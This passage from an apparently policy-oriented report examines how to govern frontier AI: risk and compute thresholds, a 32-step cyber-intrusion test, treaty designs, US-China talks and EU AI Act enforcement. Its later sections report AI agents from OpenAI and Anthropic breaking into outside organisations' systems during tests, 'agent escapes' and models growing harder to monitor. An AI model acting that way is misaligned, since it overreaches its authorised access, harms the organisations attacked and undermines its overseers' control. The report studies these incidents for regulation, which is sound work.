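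Anterola and colleagues use this step-by-step method to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They multiply the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, then compare the result with the harm expected without AI. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, on their central assumptions, a developer whose model can carry out a complete network intrusion would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an openly available service gives them. They chose many of the inputs themselves and describe the result as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

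Developers have not supplied the missing numbers either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the companies it reviewed expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI came closest for misuse, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not say what probability of such an event would make it stop.

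### Targets that could stand in for risk

A regulator could instead divide or limit something easier to measure. Training compute is the most obvious choice because operations can be added up, like tonnes of emissions. A government could allow 10^27 operations a year in total, give five developers 2 × 10^26 each, and let them trade. But if one developer bought all the permits and trained a single model, that model might be far more dangerous than five smaller ones, even though the total compute would be the same. Better algorithms would also get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed allowance would become less strict over time. Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute only as a first filter, as California and the EU already do.

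Tested capabilities are a more direct measure of danger, but they cannot be divided among developers. A regulator cannot sensibly allow each of five developers a fifth of the ability to design a pathogen, since one capable model may be enough to cause harm. It can only set one threshold for all of them, which requires a common test. Anterola and colleagues propose one for cyberattacks, a simulated break-in to a company network that takes 32 steps. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it completed the whole attack, within a fixed computing allowance, often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. The fixed allowance matters because models get further with more computing power. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. Of two models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

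Required processes, such as outside testing before release, also apply equally to every developer. A new developer can follow them from its first day without changing anyone else's duties. A regulator can still divide the cost, for example by charging developers a levy to pay for shared evaluators. The weakness of required processes is that a company can complete every step and still release a dangerous model.

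Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research (AI systems helping to build their successors) that is based on the rate of progress. An assessor would measure the existing trend and check whether a new model departs from it. Slow progress by one developer cannot offset fast progress by another, because the fastest developer sets the frontier. A limit on the growth of capabilities would therefore have to apply to each developer separately, whereas a limit on the growth of total compute could be split into shares.

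| Target | Can a regulator divide it? | Effect of a new developer or factory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Yes | Others get less, or the newcomer buys permits | Paying may be cheaper than cutting |
| Chance of catastrophe | Only on paper | Others must become safer | Nobody can verify the shares |
| Training compute | Yes | Others get less, or the newcomer buys permits | Only loosely related to danger |
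| Tested capability | No | Same threshold applies | Tests may be inconclusive |
| Required process | No, except its cost | Same process applies | May not reduce the risk |
| Rate of growth | For total compute, not capability | Same limit on capability growth applies | Progress is hard to measure |

Of the AI targets, only compute can sensibly be divided among developers, and a compute allowance would not guarantee safety. Capability thresholds, processes and limits on capability growth have to be the same for every developer, though a national risk figure could guide these rules. US nuclear regulators use their safety goals when judging whether plants in general need new requirements, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI regulators or companies similarly use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. No developer would then be assigned a share of the national risk, and if more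 companies entered the market, the regulator could tighten the threshold for all developers.

Someone would still have to enforce the common threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that California's law does not penalise a developer for falling below a standard shared across the industry. They see the EU's code of practice, or a successor to California's law, as a possible way to change that.

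## From an international agreement to national law

A legislature can impose a common threshold only on the developers its laws reach. Other companies could keep training models that the threshold would prohibit. An international agreement could close that gap, but only if governments accept its duties and write them into domestic law. In the United States, a formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the senators present, and duties on companies usually need an ordinary statute as well. Either step can fail, and a government that completes both may still not enforce the law.

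### Pledge and review

The loosest design copies the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Each government sets its own target and every five years submits a new one, which should go further than the last. Governments report on their progress every two years, and outside experts review the reports. Every five years, before the next targets are due, the parties also assess whether their combined efforts are enough to meet the agreement's goals. Governments are legally bound to submit targets and report, but missing a target does not break the agreement, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone.

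For AI, a government might pledge that by 2028 outside evaluators will test every model trained on its territory with more than 10^26 operations. It would then have to pass a law requiring developers to let the evaluators in, and report how many models the evaluators had tested. Other governments could compare the report with what they knew about the country's developers and press for a stronger pledge next time.

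Most governments could accept such an agreement because it requires little of them. The Paris Agreement has 194 parties, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how comparable treaties end. New pledges were due in February 2025, but only 57 parties had submitted theirs by September. The United States has left twice. Leaving requires a year's notice, and the agreement sets no penalty.

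The design suits AI less well than climate. Several generations of models could be released between two pledges, so an AI version would need a much shorter cycle. Emissions also add up, so a country helps by cutting its own even if others do nothing. Restraining only its own AI developers may prevent very little, since one dangerous model built elsewhere can be enough to cause the harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

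### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023 Robert Trager and others proposed using trade to enforce common standards. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, summarise the plan in a review of treaty proposals. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A new International AI Organisation sets standards for how a country should oversee its developers.
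2. Each government writes the standards into law. It might require a licence to train a model above 10^24 operations, so that cloud companies could turn away developers without one.
3. The organisation examines the country's laws and regulators, and certifies the country if they meet the standards. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country has to apply these restrictions to be certified itself.

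Civil aviation has a similar system. An international body audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries can refuse flights from countries that do it badly.

The threat works only if the certified market is large. If a country's developers earn $50 billion a year in certified countries and would earn an extra $20 billion under laxer rules at home, the country would lose money by giving up its certificate. It would gain if only a few small countries had joined and sales there came to $10 billion. Scholefield and colleagues expect other states to have a strong incentive to sign if leading states, such as the United States and China, adopt the scheme.

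Those two countries would be the hardest to discipline. Both have large home markets, and if either lost its certificate, every other member would have to restrict trade in its AI products. The organisation might hesitate to withdraw a certificate when doing so would hurt its own members. A country's certificate is also weak evidence that any particular model is safe, because a regulator can meet every standard on paper and still miss a dangerous model.

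### A treaty with outside audits

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold only while auditors judged the risk acceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. Earlier treaty proposals put the first threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

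Each government would have to require developers above the threshold to give institute staff access, including to the model's inner workings, at set intervals during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used.

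Governments would check on one another mainly by tracking hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible source of evidence, then remote sensing of data centres, then inspections. Chips that report their own location or use would reveal more, but they need further research.

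The audits are harder to share. An institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own country, so each government would have to accept the other institutes' findings. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows that allies can share audits. But the American and Chinese governments would each have to trust the other country's institute to assess that country's own models. Even an honest institute could not offer certainty, and the UK's has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

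Scholefield and colleagues set no penalty for leaving the treaty. They see trade and a share in AI's benefits as the most promising reasons to join, so a government that left would presumably lose any trade or AI benefits it had gained by joining.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would require governments to ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would hand over its code and data for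 review, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site.

Governments would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Each H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, the time they need to reach the ban is

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 1.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

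A hidden cluster within the legal size limit would therefore be too slow for a forbidden run. But it would pass 10^22 operations in about 15 days, so the limit alone would not reveal the smaller runs that need approval.

A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in three years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and into better AI chips. A domestic agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. By the draft's estimate, the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, which may be few enough to track. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could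 abuse such powers, but they think the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

To verify compliance, inspectors could use cameras and power measurements, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection, up to 20 times a year. But an inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could veto inspections of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, whose independent monitoring the draft explicitly protects.

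A government would have to give 12 months' notice to leave the agreement. During that time it would hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it worked towards superintelligence after leaving, other countries could respond with "protective actions", up to cyber sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

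| Design | What a government must do | What companies must do | Who checks | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge and review | Set its own target and report | Whatever national law requires | Expert reviewers and other governments | Reputation |
| Certification of countries | Adopt the standards and restrict trade with outsiders | Get a licence for large training runs | International organisation | Trade with certified countries |
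| Conditional treaty | Enforce audits and pauses | Admit auditors and pause if ordered | Safety institutes and hardware monitoring | Not specified |
| Superintelligence treaty | Ban large runs and some research | Stay under the limits and seek approval | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Chips, and possibly attack |

### The price of leaving

Governments may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot leave, especially when their view of AI could change quickly. Finke found that none of the comparable treaties state conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set terms for a country that wants to leave early. For an agreement limiting training compute, Finke recommends an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

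Finke would also let a government leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. If a country outside the agreement began building one, a member could be free to respond by the time it was finished. But the short notice would help a member that wanted to race ahead, since the others would have only four months to react. Scher and colleagues' longer notice period protects the remaining members better, but a government would give up far more by signing.

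Notice periods alone do not explain why countries stay in a treaty. No country has ever left the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, even though its terms for leaving are almost the same as those of the Paris Agreement. Both require a year's notice after an initial waiting period.

The Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying outside it. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stop exporting to them. They also had to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the same limits. A company that operated in a non-member country to avoid the limits therefore lost customers, and its market shrank each time another country joined. Trager's certification scheme relies on the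 same effect.

The Montreal Protocol had other advantages. Few companies made the chemicals it restricted, substitutes soon became available, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. A government that gave up frontier models would have no equivalent substitute.

The United States already withholds the best chips from China, which limits their use as a penalty for leaving an AI agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Nvidia's second-tier H200 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China has limited access left to lose and is developing its own chips. Washington would have to reverse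 its policy to offer better access as a reward for joining.

Domestic law can discourage withdrawal from a treaty in another way. If Congress had passed a statute to carry out the treaty, a president's withdrawal from the treaty would not repeal the statute. Developers would remain bound until Congress voted to release them, unless the statute tied their duties to the treaty.

### What governments and companies have agreed

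The Seoul commitments did not involve national law. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Because the companies made these promises directly, no parliament had to act and firms from rival countries could sign the same text within a day, but no government had to enforce it. When Anthropic dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026, no government had the power to object under the Seoul text.

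The G7, a group of seven large democracies, took a similar approach in 2023 with its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before release and reporting on their limits. Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has given companies a place to publish reports on how they apply the code.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention works through governments. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A country that ratifies it must make its public authorities respect principles such as transparency and accountability. For private companies, the country can apply the same principles or choose other measures that serve the convention's purpose. The convention does not cover national defence. It passes the content test for nesting only weakly, because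 it contains no compute threshold or required safety test, and two countries could both comply while imposing very different duties on a frontier developer.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House statement (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026) also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and China's State Council confirmed both in nearly the same words. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By mid-November, public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China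 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Even a hotline depends on domestic law, because a government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that the US and China would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. A likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

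Existing reporting rules fit this purpose poorly. California and New York give developers days to report, but an attack that looks deliberate could cause a crisis within hours. Developers also report to state officials, who do not run foreign policy. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This requirement would probably cover a break-in, but not necessarily a model that escaped its controls inside a laboratory.

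The talks continued in November. Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding would restrain developers only indirectly, because it applies to armed forces.

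Trump has rejected global oversight while leaving room for a deal with China. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that after meeting Xi he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". An international organisation that certified American law would clearly conflict with the first statement. An agreement between the two countries might not, but Trump also ruled out any regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A ban on training above 10^24 operations would almost certainly fail that condition.

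### What Chinese law could carry

China would also need domestic rules to carry out an agreement, and it already has some. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures for generative AI have required public-facing services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can therefore hold back a public release. But the assessments focus on matters such as forbidden content and training data, and the measures exempt research and internal use that the public cannot access. China would need new rules to carry out a treaty on large training runs or on AI agents working inside a company.

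China's voluntary frameworks address frontier AI safety more directly. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous weaknesses. A national AI safety framework, which official bodies revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. Neither document carries penalties, but Chinese regulators could turn parts of them into binding standards, much as California did with company frameworks.

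An audit treaty would also need a Chinese counterpart to the Western safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues found no official national institute in China in early 2025, though they cite research identifying five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. Foreign governments would need to know which of these could represent China and whether it could order a company to pause.

China's objections concern who would write the rules and who would gain from them. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and called for discussion within the United Nations. It would see a certification scheme that began among American allies as one of these exclusive groups. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. When US companies called for slower development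 in 2026, China suggested that a slowdown could be used to hold it back, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

Americans can make the opposite complaint. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of their own treaty, since a leader that stops gives its rivals time to catch up. Each country can therefore suspect that a halt would favour the other. To reassure both, the draft gives each a veto on the Executive Council, but these vetoes also weaken its inspections.

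### Would smaller steps do better?

Some researchers expect ambitious treaties to fail and would rather strengthen existing bodies. Scholefield and colleagues summarise the argument of Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, who point to competition between the great powers, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify treaties. Klein and Patrick envisage different groups of countries joining different initiatives. At first these would produce mostly declarations and shared norms, which might later lead to firmer agreements.

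The record of treaties gives this view some support. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, titled "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". But the study found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. That is an argument against copying the Paris Agreement and for a scheme in which members lose trade if they break the rules.

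Networks can mainly improve information, because institutes that share test results are more likely to detect a skipped safeguard. But if the penalty is close to zero, even certain detection will not stop a government that expects to gain from skipping one. A network would help more if each government were willing to keep a safeguard for as long as it could see its rival doing so. It is uncertain whether Washington and Beijing are willing to do this. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most their relationship allows.

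Governments could also begin with a limited agreement and commit in advance to strengthening it. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries promised research and cooperation but no binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those cuts two years later. For AI, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a similar framework convention that lists the planned protocols from the start and sets dates for negotiating them. Finke would reverse the order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Countries would accept limits immediately and spend the first years working out when to lift them.

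Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their treaty, starting with joint declarations and research into verification. Next, the two governments would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. Limits on training would come only after that. The incident channel is a first part of the second stage. Advance notice of training runs would require more national legislation, since a government can reliably announce a private company's plans only if the company has to disclose them first.

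## The European Union: from statute to code to company framework

The European Union already requires a form of that advance notice. A company that learns a training run will pass 10^25 operations has two weeks to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive. The model then comes under the most complete set of nested rules now in force for frontier AI, which runs from the AI Act through the Code of Practice to each developer's own safety framework. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026.

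### Which models face the heavier duties

Under Article 53, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The heavier duties in Article 55 apply only to models with "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones, so their failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

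Article 51 provides two routes into this class. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs there, but the developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this argument must rest on the model's particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should weigh, including test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

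Designation partly meets Governor Newsom's objection that small, specialised models can be as dangerous as expensive ones. The Commission could designate a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations if it turned out to be as good at hacking as the leading models. But it can designate only general-purpose models, so a system built solely to find software flaws would fall outside Article 55. Publishing a model openly does not exempt it from Article 55. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

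### Cyberattack risk in three texts

The risk that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack shows how the levels divide the work. The statute sets a very general duty. Article 55, as printed in Prighter's *Article 55*, requires developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from developing, selling or using a model. This duty does not mention attacks carried out with the model, prescribe a test or state how much risk is too much.

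The code's Safety and Security chapter fills in much of this. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and cyber offence, which it describes as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". For each one, the signatory works through roughly the same steps:

1. It describes how the harm could come about, for example through a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.
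2. It tests the model with up-to-date methods and normally brings in independent outside evaluators as well. It can skip the outsiders if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the result with limits that it set beforehand. The limits must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached.
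5. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or holds the model back.
6. It explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the safeguards include filters, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, continuous monitoring and releasing the model in phases. The signatory's framework must describe its limits and what the signatory will do when a model reaches them.

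OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 shows what a company adds. It rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At the higher "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may differ from this public one. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risk.

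| Text | Wording | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" | A duty for every model with systemic risk | Which risks, tests and limits |
| Code of Practice | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | That signatories assess this risk, by what steps, against limits set beforehand | Where the limits lie |
| OpenAI's framework | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The capability that triggers safeguards | Whether a model has reached it, and which safeguards are enough |

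The company therefore decides where to set the limit, which is the most important decision. Suppose two signatories both use the simulated 32-step network break-in that Anterola and colleagues proposed. One requires stronger safeguards once a model has completed the attack at least once, the other once it succeeds in half of its attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, so it would cross the first limit but not the second. Both companies could follow every step of the code. The AI Office could still tell the second company that its limit is too lenient to satisfy Article 55, but neither the Act nor the code gives a number to support that argument.

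### Signing, and the alternative

Signing the code gives a developer an easier way to prove compliance but does not guarantee that it will be found compliant. Under the Act, only developers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are legally presumed to comply. Until such a standard exists for these duties, developers may rely on the code. The Commission has indicated that it will mainly check whether signatories are following the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

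A signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law. The Commission can fine a developer for infringing the Act, withholding information or access, or disobeying an order, but not for breaching the code itself. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation required by the code, the AI Office would still have to show that the company had breached its duties under Article 55. The missing evaluation would be good evidence, and the company could no longer rely on the code in its defence.

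The code affects even developers that have not signed it. *Article 55* requires them to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. As of January 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had not signed. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. This is true of the leading American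 developers but not of the main Chinese ones.

### From a question to a recall

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks, which it has held with developers since 2025. If these are not enough, it can use formal powers.

The European Commission's first power is to request information. Under the Commission's text of *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request.

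If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The developer must provide access, which can include source code, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. A regulation in force since August 10, 2026 (summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*) sets out the technical means of access and gives developers the right to respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

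Article 93 then allows the Commission to order changes. Under the original wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with the more basic duties in Articles 53 and 54. It can require safeguards when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The first power does not cover Article 55, so the Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can order new safeguards against risks such as cyberattacks. A recall cannot retrieve copies of a model that its developer has already published for anyone to download.

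A developer can avoid an order by offering its own safeguards during talks with the AI Office. The Commission may then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This is the most direct way in EU law to turn a frontier developer's promise into an obligation, and it requires no new legislation.

A company risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover even before the other powers have failed, for example if it gives a misleading answer to the first request.

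The Commission's progress along this path depends on whether it can test frontier models. In May 2026 it still relied on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without obtaining the model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested. The law has since ended this reliance on voluntary access, but only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In September the Commission was still building secure environments for its own tests, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

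### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose law firm represents AI developers in the EU, and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give this date. An article on Mondaq says August 29, but that cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26.

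More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, mostly because they had not published the required summary of their training data. A smaller group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the AI Office wanted to know how these companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

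Article 55 of the AI Act requires "adversarial testing" without saying who must do it. The code adds the outside evaluators, though Virkkunen has since described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself. A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own staff are enough, but would then have to persuade the Commission that their tests were as reliable as outside ones.

The Commission's next questions concerned the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and a similar case at Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. By October 9, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions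 OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, 2026, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

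On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Any such case would first have to settle whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone.

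The Commission could answer that the exclusion does not obviously apply to later tests of a model that was already on the EU market. It could also cite Article 55, which expressly covers risks that come from a model's development. Some of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A company could reply that Article 55 covers only risks in models it later sells. If the company's reading won, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before the statute applied to it, and the code's measures for that period would be voluntary in practice.

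### Do the levels control one another?

The link between the Act and the code easily passes the content test. Article 56 requires a code to cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and nothing in a code can release a company from them. The link between the code and a company's framework also passes, but mostly because of the code's procedural requirements. The code determines which risks a signatory must assess and in what order it must work, while the company chooses its own limits.

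A clause in OpenAI's framework could strain this link by letting the company relax its own requirements, subject to several conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Article 55 has no such exception. If OpenAI used the clause for a model sold in Europe, the AI Office would have to decide whether the remaining safeguards were enough, and its decision would show how much EU rules limit company frameworks in practice.

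The Commission has all three answerability powers that Rost lists, but so far it has mainly demanded justifications. It still learns about some incidents from journalists and has not yet penalised a developer over safety. In the EU, a company that ignores its own framework answers for it only indirectly, through Article 55, whereas in California the breach is itself a violation.

The EU system passes the change test most clearly. Designation brings a developer under Article 55 whether it agrees or not, and a signatory must complete a framework within about four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies. If legislators rewrote Article 55, a code that no longer matched it would stop being useful as proof of compliance. The change may take time to reach older models, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

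### Companies as co-authors

Frontier developers helped write the code that the AI Office now uses to judge them. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite developers to take part in drafting, and the office held workshops for them separately from the larger meetings. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The companies had an obvious interest in favouring measures that they already took or could easily adopt.

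Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, though. They published three drafts and took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including academics, civil society groups and national authorities. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives then assessed the code and found it adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued binding rules of its own. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the code's requirements went further than at least one large developer would accept, though a company may object even to a weak rule.

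There was also a practical reason to involve the companies, since developers have much of the expertise and inside information that detailed rules require, as Schuett and colleagues argued. An expert who had never seen how a laboratory tests its models could easily write a measure that nobody could carry out. This justifies consulting developers about which tests are possible, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. The code nevertheless leaves that decision to them initially.

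Company influence is therefore a greater concern in the frameworks than in the code. Signatories choose their own limits, run most of the tests and appoint the outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that the AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 how independent and qualified those evaluators should be. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others similarly complain that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and what its tests found.

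## Laws that make a company keep its own safety framework

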